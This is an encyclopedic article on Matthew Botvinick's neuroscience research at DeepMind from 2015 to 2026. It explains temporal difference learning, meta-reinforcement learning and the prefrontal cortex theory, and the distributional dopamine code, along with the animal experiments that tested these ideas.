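# Matthew Botvinick and DeepMind's neuroscience research, 2015 to 2026

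## How Botvinick came to lead neuroscience at DeepMind, and what the team was for

Matthew Botvinick is a psychiatrist and cognitive neuroscientist who led neuroscience research at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, from the mid-2010s. His team built artificial agents that learn from reward and used them to explain how brains learn. The team's best-known results are a theory of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, and a theory of dopamine, a chemical messenger central to learning. Part of the team later studied what people want from AI and how groups that disagree can find common ground. Botvinick has since left DeepMind, and joined Anthropic, another AI company, in 2026 to lead its work on AI and the rule of law.

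### From psychiatry to DeepMind

Botvinick came to neuroscience through medicine. As a medical student at Cornell, he told the adviser on his psychiatry rotation that he had always wanted to know how the brain works, but doubted anyone was doing scientific research on the part that interested him. The adviser lent him the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), and he read them cover to cover, as he recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Matt Botvinick* (2020).

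The psychologist Jay McClelland and the other contributors to those books proposed that thought arises from many simple, neuron-like units working at once, with a learning procedure that adjusts the connections between them. Deep learning grew out of this work. In a debate of the period about the English past tense, some psychologists held that the mind stores a rule (add "-ed") and a list of exceptions. The network modellers replied that the exceptions have patterns of their own, and that a network trained on real language can learn the rule and the patterns together. This attention to the untidiness of human behaviour attracted Botvinick.

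He went on to Carnegie Mellon University, then a centre of neural network research, and earned a doctorate there in 2001 while completing a residency in psychiatry. *Matthew M. Botvinick*, his entry in the academic genealogy database Neurotree, lists Jonathan Cohen and David Plaut as his supervisors and *The regulation of control* as his thesis. The thesis was about cognitive control, the ability to override a habit when the situation calls for something else. He later gave the example of offering an elbow instead of a hand during the 2020 pandemic. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex find such switches hard, and Botvinick has called that region his area of expertise, "if I have one".

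Botvinick taught at the University of Pennsylvania until 2007 and then at Princeton. There he also worked on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a learner chooses subgoals as well as the individual actions that lead to them.

Sources disagree about when Botvinick joined DeepMind. Two biographies, the Simons Foundation's *Matthew Botvinick, M.D., Ph.D* and iCivics' *Matthew Botvinick*, give 2016. But he told Hartle (2019), for the Carnegie Mellon profile *Thinking Outside the Brain*, that he took a sabbatical from Princeton in 2015 to see what DeepMind was doing and catch up on machine learning. "I never left," he added. Most likely, he arrived as a visitor in 2015 and gave up his Princeton post the year after.

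### Reward, prediction error and dopamine

Most of the team's work is based on reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Nobody tells the learner which action is correct, so it has to balance exploring against using what it already knows. Many methods rely on an estimate of *value*, the total future reward the learner can expect from its current situation, with later rewards usually counting for less.

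The difficulty is that the full reward may lie many steps ahead. Temporal difference learning, an algorithm from the 1980s, gets round this by comparing each prediction with the one that follows it, so the learner need not wait for the final outcome. The gap between them is the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value of the situation the learner is leaving, V(next) is the value of the one it is entering, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

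Suppose a rat hears a tone at unpredictable moments and gets a drop of juice, worth 1, just afterwards. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and that the learner changes the tone's value by one tenth of each error. At first the tone's value is 0, and no further reward is due after the juice, so when the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. The learner then raises the tone's value to 0.1, and the next drop of juice produces an error of only 0.9.

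After many trials the tone is worth about 1, and the juice no longer produces an error, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The error now comes at the tone, which the rat cannot predict. Going from silence, worth roughly 0, to the tone gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Recordings from dopamine neurons, a group of cells in the midbrain, show much the same sequence. The cells fire in a burst after an unexpected reward. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, the burst follows the cue, and firing dips if the reward fails to come. In the early 1990s neuroscientists knew these cells were involved in reward but could not explain why their responses changed with training. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, describe how a few researchers who knew both fields recognised the prediction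 error in the mid-1990s and proposed that the brain calculates it, broadcasts it through dopamine and learns from it. Thousands of experiments have since supported the idea, though Botvinick is more guarded, saying that dopamine may do other things too but that this is "at least roughly" one of them.

The team modeled much of what it attempted on that history. Temporal difference learning drew a good deal on animal experiments, especially the finding that a cue can gain significance from another cue without being paired directly with food. Computer scientists turned the idea into an algorithm, which neuroscientists then used to interpret their recordings.

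### Networks with a memory

Early reinforcement learning programs kept a separate estimate for each situation, so nothing they learned about one carried over to similar ones. Deep reinforcement learning replaces these separate estimates with a neural network that learns how to represent its input. For years, combining reinforcement learning with neural networks was unstable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) date the breakthrough to 2013, when DeepMind presented its deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score.

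Recurrent networks have loops in their connections, so activity can circulate and carry a trace of earlier inputs. Such a network can hold information in its connection weights, which change slowly over many rounds of training, and in its activity, which changes from moment to moment and can track recent inputs even if the weights stay fixed. Neuroscientists similarly distinguish lasting changes at synapses, the contacts between neurons, from working memory, which depends on continuing activity in the prefrontal cortex and other regions. In 2006, Botvinick and Plaut had published a recurrent network model of how people remember a short list in order.

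He also brought a research method that dates from the 1980s. Researchers train a neural network on the same task as a rat, a monkey or a person, then check whether units deep inside it respond as neurons in the brain do. Botvinick said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the resemblance turns up "over and over", often enough that he doubted it was coincidence, but he acknowledged that the whole picture could be wrong. The method treats a unit's activity as a neuron's firing rate and ignores the timing of individual spikes, which some neuroscientists think matters.

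### The people

Neuroscience had an unusual standing at DeepMind because Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and ran the company, was a neuroscientist. In his academic research, he had studied the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for memory, and its role in imagining scenes. By October 2019 Botvinick was director of neuroscience research and had a team of 50, according to Hartle.

The team's members came from several disciplines. Jane Wang had a doctorate in applied physics from the University of Michigan and had moved into cognitive neuroscience at Northwestern University before she joined, according to CogX's *Jane Wang*. Zeb Kurth-Nelson studied computer science at Iowa State, then took a doctorate in neuroscience at Minnesota in 2009, according to the Max Planck UCL Centre's *Zeb Kurth-Nelson*. He published on decision making and memory with colleagues at University College London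 (UCL).

Kevin Miller had the longest tie to Botvinick. Neurotree's *Kevin J. Miller* lists Botvinick and Carlos Brody as his doctoral supervisors at Princeton, where Miller studied how the brain makes plans. In 2018 he moved to London to work at both UCL and DeepMind. Miller said in Dartmouth's *Alumni Stories* (2019) that he trains rodents to play structured games, records their choices and neural signals, and designs software agents that play the same games. Christopher Summerfield, an experimental psychologist at Oxford, and Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist at UCL, also combined university posts with work at DeepMind.

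Will Dabney worked closely with these people but was not in Botvinick's group. He had a doctorate in computer science from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and came from the AI side, where he helped develop methods that learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. When Botvinick described in 2020 how the team's dopamine study began, he called Dabney "one of my collaborators" and Kurth-Nelson "a guy in my group". The study began when Dabney asked Kurth-Nelson a question, before either of them brought Botvinick in, so it did not start at Botvinick's direction.

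Botvinick also collaborated on research well beyond the brain. ML Anthology's *Botvinick, Matthew* lists conference papers from 2017 and 2018 that he wrote with Irina Higgins on how neural networks learn visual concepts, and with Neil Rabinowitz on "machine theory of mind", which attempts to build a system that models other agents.

### The case for studying brains

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (July 2017), Hassabis, Kumaran, Summerfield and Botvinick set out why an AI company should study brains. DeepMind's neuroscientists were making the case for their own field. They start from the premise that there are a vast number of possible designs for a general intelligence and that very few of them work. The human brain is the only existing proof that one can.

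From this they draw two reasons for studying the brain closely. The first is inspiration, because a mechanism found in the brain may suggest a new algorithm. The second is validation, because finding an algorithm in the brain that engineers already use is evidence that it could form part of a general intelligence. Validation can also guide engineering effort, since an algorithm that performs poorly in machines may deserve more work if it is central to the brain.

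"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" focuses on what a brain system is for and the procedure it follows, and much less on the biological details that carry the procedure out. In engineering, it states, "what works is ultimately all that matters." It distinguishes this approach from the Blue Brain Project, which tried to simulate neural circuits closely.

Their best-known example of inspiration is experience replay, a component of DQN. Successive frames of a video game are very similar, and a network that learns from them in order tends to become unstable, so DQN stores past experiences and trains on them again later. Replay also occurs in rats. Cells in the hippocampus that fire in sequence as a rat runs through a maze fire in the same sequence while it rests. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick noted in *AI and Neuroscience* (2017) that interfering with this replay harms the animal's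 later performance. On one prominent theory, the hippocampus records an event after a single exposure, and the rest of the cortex then learns it gradually through replay.

The 2017 review presents DQN's replay as directly inspired by theories of this kind. In 2020, however, Botvinick and colleagues credited the technique to a 1991 paper by the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin and gave an engineering reason for it: replaying experiences in random order imitates the random sampling that makes ordinary supervised training stable. The classic statement of the hippocampal theory cited in the 2017 review dates from 1995, four years after Lin's paper. Brain research may well have encouraged DeepMind's engineers to use replay, but the method was already available.

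A second example, elastic weight consolidation, can be traced more clearly to neuroscience. A network trained on one task and then on another usually loses its ability to do the first, because the new training overwrites the weights that task depended on. Imaging studies in animals had shown that learning enlarges some of the tiny spines on which synapses sit, and that these spines stay enlarged for months, even as the animal learns other things. When experimenters reversed the enlargement, the animals forgot what they had learned. The algorithm protects a network's weights in a similar way. It estimates how important each weight was to the first task, then holds that weight near its old value, as if by a spring that is stiffer for more important weights. The network can still learn the second task, mostly by changing weights that the first did not depend on.

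Hassabis and colleagues conceded that neuroscience has rarely given AI a finished solution, and has more often raised useful questions and provided first hints of a mechanism. Validation from neuroscience is also limited, because finding an algorithm in the brain shows that an intelligent system can use it, but not that a machine needs it.

In practice the team leaned towards validation. Botvinick said in 2020 that in much of its work so far, the team had taken ideas from AI and asked whether the brain does something related. He thought AI was ahead at the time, with many ideas that might have counterparts in the brain, and he expected neuroscience to take the lead again before long. So in its first years the team's work benefited neuroscience more directly than AI. DeepMind's engineers mainly gained more confidence in methods they already had.

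### How to staff such a team

Botvinick said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it took a special kind of person to be world-class in both AI and neuroscience, adding, "And I am not on that list." He knew a few people who were expert in both. He thought the complexity of the tools was the obstacle, since hands-on AI research at the frontier requires considerable engineering skill and neuroscience had recently gained many new methods.

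Botvinick's approach was to hire people ranging from pure neuroscientists to pure engineers, and to keep them talking to one another. He said that every discipline has blind spots and "unfortunate obsessions", and that people from different backgrounds help each other get unstuck. He thought this was true even of projects purely about AI, where it had helped to have some colleagues with doctorates in neuroscience or psychology.

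Botvinick placed himself near the middle of that range, and he admitted that this kept him from being a true technical expert in either field. He hoped instead to spot connections between the two. When the interviewer brought up research on agents that learn alongside other agents, some of it from his own team, Botvinick said he would not want to claim he had led the way.

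## 2016 to 2018: networks that learn how to learn, and a theory of prefrontal cortex

The team's first major result began as an attempt to fix a weakness in AI. By 2016 deep reinforcement learning had produced programs that could beat people at Atari games and Go. But each program needed a vast amount of practice, and what it learned in one game helped little in another, whereas a person can pick up the basics of an unfamiliar video game in minutes. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tried to close some of this gap by training a network on a family of related tasks, so that it could use what the tasks have in common to learn each new one faster. They called the method deep meta-reinforcement learning.

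### Training a network to learn by itself

In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses between options, or "arms", and must discover their payout odds by trying them. An ordinary reinforcement learning program slowly adjusts its weights until it favours the better arm, and if the odds change it has to adjust them again. Wang and her co-authors instead trained a recurrent network on thousands of bandits, each with different odds.

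At the start of each episode, the computer drew a new bandit at random and cleared the network's activity. Before each pull, the network received its last action, the reward that followed and the number of the pull. It then output a probability for each arm. A standard algorithm called advantage actor-critic adjusted the weights, making an action more likely if it had turned out better than the network had predicted.

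Because the odds changed with every episode, the weights could not usefully store which arm was best. They could, however, store a way of finding out: try both arms, keep a running record of the results in the network's activity, and settle on the better one. Formally, the action at step t can depend on everything that has happened since the episode began:

x₀, a₀, r₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, xₜ

Here x is what the network observes, a is its action and r is the reward. Training adjusts the weights to maximize average reward across the family of tasks.

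After 20,000 episodes the researchers froze the weights and gave the network 300 new bandits. It still learned which arm was better in each, and because its weights were fixed, it could only have done so through its activity. When they trained it without the reward input, it performed at chance.

The system has two learning algorithms, a slow one that the researchers wrote and a fast one that training produced, and the two can behave quite differently. In one experiment the odds drifted quickly during some episodes and slowly during others. The network learned to give recent results more weight when the odds were changing fast, and it did better than a standard learning rule with the best fixed learning rate.

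### How well it played

The simplest test used two arms with independent odds and 100 pulls. Wang and colleagues measured regret, the expected reward a player gives up by not always choosing the best arm. They compared the network with three established methods:

- UCB (upper confidence bound) picks the arm with the highest plausible payout, which favours arms it has tried less.
- Thompson sampling draws a random guess at each arm's odds, consistent with the results so far, and plays the arm with the highest guess.
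- Gittins indices score each arm by its likely payout plus the value of what another pull would teach. The 2016 paper treats them as the optimal strategy for this problem.

The network had less regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than Gittins indices. These results are averages of the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so they show what the method can achieve rather than how a typical run performs. To avoid inflating the scores, the researchers chose the five using half of the test episodes and scored them on the other half.

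Meta-learning is most useful when the tasks share some structure. The researchers next linked the two arms, so that if one gave a reward 75% of the time, the other did so 25% of the time, and each pull gave information about both. Networks trained on linked arms did about as well on them as Gittins indices, and better than networks trained on independent arms. But they did worse when the arms were independent, because they had learned to rely on the link.

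A bandit with 11 arms shows how much a learned strategy can gain. One of the first ten arms, the winner, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The 11th pays a tenth of the winner's number, so a payout of 0.2 means arm 2 is the winner. The winner changes every episode, and the player gets only five pulls per episode.

The informative arm pays 0.55 on average, while a random pick among the other ten pays (5 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 1.4. Buying the information therefore costs 0.85 on the first pull, but every later pull can then earn 5:

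0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55

Suppose the player tries the ordinary arms one by one and stays with the winner once it turns up. It has a one in ten chance of turning up on any given pull, for totals of 25, 21, 17, 13 or 9 depending on how early that happens. Half the time it does not turn up at all, and the total is 5:

0.1 × (25 + 21 + 17 + 13 + 9) + 0.5 × 5 = 11

The trained network gave up immediate reward to pull the informative arm, then played the winner. Thompson sampling searched through the ordinary arms even when the researchers gave it the true odds in advance, and UCB kept trying new arms after it had found the winner. The comparison favours the network in one respect, because the informative arm was always number 11. Training could build that fact into the weights, so the network had to work out only the winner's position each time.

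### Two tasks from animal research

The remaining experiments included two tasks that neuroscientists and psychologists already used. In one, the two-step task, the player chooses between two actions, A and B. A leads to place X 75% of the time and to place Y otherwise, while B does the reverse. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and the player has to learn which is which.

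Suppose a player chooses A, happens to land in Y and gets a reward. A *model-free* learner, which simply repeats rewarded actions, will choose A again. A *model-based* learner, which learns where each action usually leads, will switch to B because B is the usual route to Y. The network's choices followed the model-based pattern, although a model-free algorithm had trained it.

The network could have made these choices without planning. Thomas Akam and colleagues had shown in 2015 that a model-free system can make the same choices if it represents the situation suitably, for example by tracking which place is currently giving rewards. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network did something similar.

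The other task came from the psychologist Harry Harlow, who in 1949 gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After several trials he replaced both objects. With enough practice, the monkeys needed only one trial with each new pair to learn which object hid the food, whether their first choice was right or wrong.

In the DeepMind version, the network saw a simulated screen of 84 by 84 pixels and turned its view towards one of two photographs, receiving a reward of 1 or −1. Successful networks chose correctly from the second trial onwards, even with photographs they had never seen in training. But even with the best settings, only 43% of runs reached top performance when the network had two stacked recurrent layers, and 26% when it had one. The runs in each group differed only in their random starting point.

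### Who had the idea first

The central idea was older than DeepMind. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell trained a recurrent network on a series of related problems, giving it the correct answer after each step. The network could then learn new problems with its weights fixed. Neil Cotter and Conwell had published "Fixed-weight networks can learn" in 1990. Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues combined meta-learning with reinforcement learning in 1996, without a neural network, and seem to have coined the term "meta-RL". The 2016 paper credits all of this work. Its contribution was to replace the correct answers with rewards, so the network had to learn how to explore.

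In work from OpenAI, Yan Duan, John Schulman and colleagues trained recurrent networks in essentially the same way as the DeepMind team and called the method RL². Their paper appeared while the DeepMind team was finishing its own. Wang and colleagues called the two studies complementary, since Duan's group had mainly used tasks with little shared structure and Wang's group was most interested in tasks with a lot of it. The two groups deserve equal credit for the AI method, but only the DeepMind team went on to build a theory of the brain from it.

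### The theory of prefrontal cortex

According to Botvinick, the theory began when this AI result reminded the group's neuroscientists of the prefrontal cortex. The combination of slow changes in weights and fast changes in activity resembled something they already found puzzling.

In the standard account, animals learn from reward because dopamine's prediction errors change their synapses. But recordings from the prefrontal cortex found neurons that encoded recent choices and rewards and the value of each option, as if the region ran a reinforcement learning algorithm of its own. Dopamine signals also reflected the rules of a task, which simple trial-and-error learning would not capture.

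Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), writing in *Nature Neuroscience* with five colleagues, proposed that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to learn. Their theory starts from three premises from earlier research. First, the prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures it connects to work as a recurrent network that receives information about recent actions and rewards. Second, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in that network. Third, animals face many related tasks. If these premises hold, dopamine should gradually shape the prefrontal cortex into a fast learner that adapts through changes in its activity.

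The team tested the theory by training networks on six sets of tasks from earlier experiments and then freezing the weights. The networks reproduced these findings:

- Monkeys divided their choices between two targets roughly in proportion to what each had paid, and their prefrontal neurons tracked the last choice, the last reward and the current values. Units in the network did the same.
- People learned faster when payout odds were unstable. The network did too, and about 37% of its units tracked how unstable the odds were.
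- After a monkey found that one target had stopped paying, its dopamine neurons responded differently to the other target straight away, before the monkey had tried it again. The network's prediction errors changed in the same way.
- On the two-step task, rats behaved like model-based learners, and brain scans of people showed prediction errors to match. In the network, a model-based algorithm accounted for 89% of the variation in prediction errors and a model-free one for almost none.
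- Harlow's monkeys came to need only one trial. Of 50 networks, 14 reached top performance, and these had similar learning curves.
- Blocking or triggering dopamine release in animals changed which lever they preferred.

The model explains why dopamine signals seem to reflect the rules of a task. The expectation behind each prediction error comes from the prefrontal network, so once that network has learned the rules, the prediction errors reflect them too.

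The last simulation departed furthest from the standard account, in which researchers usually assume that artificial dopamine signals change an animal's choices by altering its synapses. Here the network also received the prediction error as an input, and changing that input shifted the network's preference while every weight stayed fixed. Dopamine might therefore both train the prefrontal cortex slowly and carry information to it about the latest reward. The paper presents this second role only as a possibility, since the taste of juice could carry the same information.

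Reproducing known results is fairly weak evidence, because the team chose the experiments and looked for similar patterns instead of close numerical fits. In DeepMind's announcement, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) wrote that they had demonstrated that the key ingredients of meta-reinforcement learning exist in the brain. That overstates the result, because they took those ingredients from earlier studies and used simulations to show what could follow from them. The *Nature Neuroscience* paper also made testable predictions. Disrupting dopamine bursts during early training should prevent model-based behaviour from developing, and shutting down the prefrontal cortex should stop dopamine signals from reflecting task rules.

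### Tests in animals

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), by Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, is the closest test so far. The team studied mice that chose between two water spouts by licking left or right. One spout was more likely to be refilled, and the better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice became better at following recent rewards. The team focused on the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes.

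If the theory is right, the mice should need changes in their synapses to learn this skill but not to use it. The researchers gave neurons in the region a light-sensitive protein that blocks the strengthening of synapses, and switched it on for three seconds after every choice. Over 30 sessions, five mice with the blocker learned more slowly than five without it. In five other mice that had already mastered the task, the blocker had no detectable effect. But on trials when the researchers silenced the region's activity, six trained mice largely stopped using their reward history.

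The theory predicts this pattern, though the groups were small and the blocker leaves some kinds of synaptic change intact. The experiment supports the idea that slow changes in synapses enable fast learning through neural activity, but it cannot show that dopamine directs those changes because it did not manipulate dopamine.

In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024), Marta Blanco-Pozo, Thomas Akam and Mark Walton at Oxford trained mice on a two-step task. Rewards strongly affected what the mice chose next, and dopamine signals reflected knowledge of the task's rules. But stimulating dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome in seven mice, or inhibiting them in seven others, did not change the next choice. Both manipulations did affect behaviour in simpler control tests, so the equipment was working.

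The result fits the claim that trained animals do not need dopamine-driven changes to their synapses after every trial. It counts against the suggestion that dopamine carries information about the latest reward to the prefrontal cortex, at least in this task. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also proposed a competing account of training, in which the cortex learns by predicting what the animal will observe next and dopamine trains only the basal ganglia, deeper structures that help select actions. Their model reproduced their main findings, including that stimulating dopamine did not change the animal's next choice.

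More recent studies show the change from slow to fast learning in greater detail. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026), Sun, Comrie and colleagues recorded 70 to 500 prefrontal neurons a day in each of four rats while the rats learned a new rule. The rats foraged in three patches with two food ports each. If a rat stayed in a patch, the chance of food at each port fell by 80% on the next visit, and it recovered only when the rat went elsewhere.

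On the first day, a reward made prefrontal activity shift towards staying in the patch, and a missed reward shifted it towards leaving. By days five to seven, the activity moved towards leaving in both cases, as it should if the rat expected the food to run out. In three of the four rats, activity also began to reset more strongly when the rat entered a recovered patch, before it knew whether it would find food. The researchers did not examine synapses, so they could not tell what produced the change.

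The effect may not be limited to the prefrontal cortex. In *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) taught mice which odours predicted which outcomes. Mice trained on fixed pairings relied on changes in the synapses of the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning. Mice whose pairings kept reversing learned to update values without those changes. They adapted faster but also forgot faster. Recurrent networks went through the same transition even though their weights never stopped changing.

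The theory's account of fast learning has held up better than its claim that dopamine builds the ability to learn fast. The experiments support the idea that trained animals adapt through neural activity, but none of these studies disrupted dopamine throughout early training, which would be the most direct test of dopamine's role. Recording from the start of training also matters. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), the mice had about ten days of preliminary training before recording began. They may already have switched strategies by then, so the data could not show whether a switch took place.

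### Cognitive science, language models and Wang's later work

Psychologists have adopted meta-learning to build models of the mind. Many existing models describe an ideal learner who weighs evidence by the rules of probability, but the calculations are often too hard to carry out. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), Marcel Binz, Ishita Dasgupta and others, including Botvinick and Wang, argued that a network trained on enough sample tasks will approximate the ideal learner without anyone writing out the equations. Researchers can also limit the network's size to imitate the limits of human thinking. The choice of training tasks matters a great deal, as it did for the linked bandits, and a poor choice could make a model look more or less human than it should.

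Language models show a similar ability, called in-context learning. If a prompt contains a few worked examples of a new task, the model can often continue the pattern even though its weights stay fixed. In their 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI researchers described this as fast learning inside a slower process of training, and named RL² and Hochreiter's 2001 work as the closest precedents. Most language models are built on a type of network called a transformer. *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a study of transformers, lists RL² and the DeepMind paper as early examples of in-context reinforcement learning.

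The comparison is limited because the training differs. Wang's networks learned from reward, practising on families of tasks that researchers had designed. A language model first learns to predict text, and nobody sets out its tasks in advance. The 2016 experiments show that training can produce a second learning method inside a network, but they do not explain why training on ordinary text should do so.

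Wang stayed at DeepMind and worked on several of these questions. In 2019 she, Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and others showed that a network trained by meta-reinforcement learning could choose informative experiments and infer cause and effect from the results. In 2021 she led the development of Alchemy, a video game in which the rules for transforming stones with potions change every episode. Two strong agents failed to learn how to learn the game, so the success of meta-learning on bandit tasks had not carried over to a much richer one.

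In 2022 Stephanie Chan, Wang, Jay McClelland and others tested whether patterns found in ordinary text could lead to in-context learning. They trained transformers on labelled images and varied how often each kind of image appeared. The transformers developed in-context learning when the same items came in bursts and many categories were rare, as with words in natural language. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not.

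## 2018 to the present: dopamine, a research programme and the lab's next leaders

The theory of prefrontal cortex kept the standard account of dopamine, in which it signals a single prediction error, measured against the average reward an animal expects. The team's next major result, published in *Nature* in January 2020, challenged that account. It drew on distributional reinforcement learning, which Dabney had helped to develop.

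### Learning a range of rewards

Suppose one bet pays 0 or 10 on the flip of a fair coin, and another always pays 5. Ordinary temporal difference learning gives both a value of 5, so it cannot tell them apart. A distributional learner makes many predictions of the same reward in parallel. Each prediction Vᵢ has its own channel, which compares it with the reward r to get an error, δᵢ = r − Vᵢ. The channel then adjusts its prediction at one of two rates:

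Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + aᵢ⁺ × δᵢ if the error is positive

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + aᵢ⁻ × δᵢ if the error is zero or negative

A channel with equal rates settles at the average. If a⁺ is the larger rate, good surprises move the prediction more than bad ones of the same size, so the prediction settles above the average. In the coin flip, wins and losses are equally common, so the prediction V stops drifting when a⁺ × (10 − V) equals a⁻ × V. That gives V = 10 × a⁺ / (a⁺ + a⁻).

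| a⁺ / (a⁺ + a⁻) | Coin flip between 0 and 10 | Certain 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 5 |

The channel in the last row has rates of 0.08 and 0.02. When its prediction is 8, a win produces an error of 2 and raises the prediction by 0.16, while a loss produces an error of −8 and lowers it by 0.16. If the reward is always 5, a channel's error is zero once its prediction reaches 5, whatever its rates.

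Statisticians call these settling points expectiles. They generalise the mean as percentiles generalise the median, and a full set of them describes the whole distribution. When rewards arrive over several steps, each channel's error also includes a discounted sample from the reward predictions for the next situation.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) reported in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* that distributional reinforcement learning can at least double the performance of deep learning systems. Their Atari agent used 200 predictions where DQN has one. Engineers found that the method worked before they knew why. Botvinick gave one reason on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that a network that learns only averages tends to represent two situations with the same average as identical, and so loses a distinction it may need for another task.

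### How the dopamine study began

Dabney had asked Kurth-Nelson whether dopamine might carry something like this distributional code. They searched the literature and, after Botvinick joined them, began talking to Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory at Harvard had recorded dopamine neurons in mice. Botvinick said the paper "simply wouldn't have happened without him". The published paper lists Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick as equal contributors.

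They worked out what a distributional code should look like in tasks that Uchida had already studied, then reanalysed his recordings. In one task, six mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. In the other, five mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a drop.

On the standard theory, all the neurons compare a drop with the same average, so they should all switch from a dip in firing to a burst at about the same drop size. But among 40 dopamine neurons, this reversal point varied widely, from between the two smallest drops to between the two largest. A drop of 5 microlitres made 13 of the cells fire significantly above their usual rate and 10 significantly below it. Noise could not explain the spread, because reversal points estimated from half the trials predicted those from the other half, with a correlation of 0.58.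 Differences between mice could not explain it either, because in a single animal 6 of 16 cells fired above their usual rate and 5 below.

The odours gave a similar result. Some neurons responded to the 50% odour almost as strongly as to the 90% one, and others responded to it more as they did to the 10% one. Of 31 cells, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic, while chance alone would produce about three in total. Neighbouring cells that release GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, showed the same mixture. Earlier work had suggested that these cells supply the predictions that dopamine neurons use.

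A more specific prediction was that neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises should also have higher reversal points, because channels that amplify positive errors more than negative ones learn higher predictions. The recordings showed a strong correlation between the two, which also held within the animal with the most recorded cells.

Finally, the researchers tried to reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. They treated each cell's reversal point and its balance between positive and negative responses as one expectile, then searched for the distribution that best fitted all 40 expectiles. The result matched several peaks in the real distribution of drop sizes. The same procedure failed on simulated neurons that followed the standard theory. The analysis pooled cells from six mice, so it does not show that any single mouse encoded the whole distribution.

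### How strong the evidence was

"Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error", a 2016 paper from Uchida's laboratory, had described the drop-size task. It stressed how similar the cells' response curves were, whereas the 2020 study looked at where each curve crossed zero. Dabney and colleagues pointed out that researchers usually average over many neurons, which hides differences between them, and that earlier reports had treated the variation as incidental or as measurement error.

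Most of the cells came from different recording sessions, so a mouse that expected more water on some days than on others could have made the cells look more varied than they were. The researchers found no link between how much the mice licked in anticipation and how optimistic each cell was. That makes this explanation unlikely, although few cells were recorded at the same time.

The larger gap was the lack of causal evidence. The mice already knew the tasks, and nobody changed the activity of optimistic or pessimistic cells to see whether the animals learned a different distribution. That experiment was among the paper's untested predictions. In their summary for DeepMind, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson nevertheless wrote that the discovery "validates distributional reinforcement learning" because the brain already uses it. Botvinick was more careful later in 2020, when he called the findings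 an "initial indication" and said he hoped they would replicate.

### Later tests and competing explanations

*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024), a follow-up that Kurth-Nelson co-wrote, examined the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, a prefrontal region involved in evaluating choices. It reports that single neurons there also encoded different reward predictions, which varied with the balance between each neuron's positive and negative responses. The neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises, which the 2020 study could not show because it had measured only what the mice had already learned.

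The most direct evidence about dopamine's role came from Uchida's laboratory. In 2025 Adam Lowet, Uchida and colleagues reported that neurons in the mouse striatum, the main target of dopamine neurons, carried information about both the average size of a reward and how much it varied. Destroying the dopamine supply disrupted the information about variability but not the information about the average. The same year, Joseph Paton's group in Lisbon reported that dopamine neurons differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards as well as in the reward sizes they are tuned to. Together the cells could signal when a reward might come and how large it might be.

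*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* describes simulations of groups of dopamine neurons that project to different parts of the striatum, with learning rates fitted to recorded cells. The groups projecting to the dorsomedial striatum and the core of the nucleus accumbens estimated rewards more accurately than a mixture of all the cells. Those projecting to the dorsolateral and ventrolateral striatum consistently underestimated rewards, so in the model they would keep releasing dopamine for rewards the animal fully expected. The result supports variety among dopamine neurons but not the idea that all of them form a single, well-calibrated code.

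Researchers also disagree about where the variety comes from. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* traces it to normalisation, a common process in the brain that scales a neuron's response relative to other inputs, so that the response levels off as the input grows. If neurons differ in how they scale rewards, they will also differ in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises. On this account, distributional learning could be a consequence of how neurons generally encode quantities.

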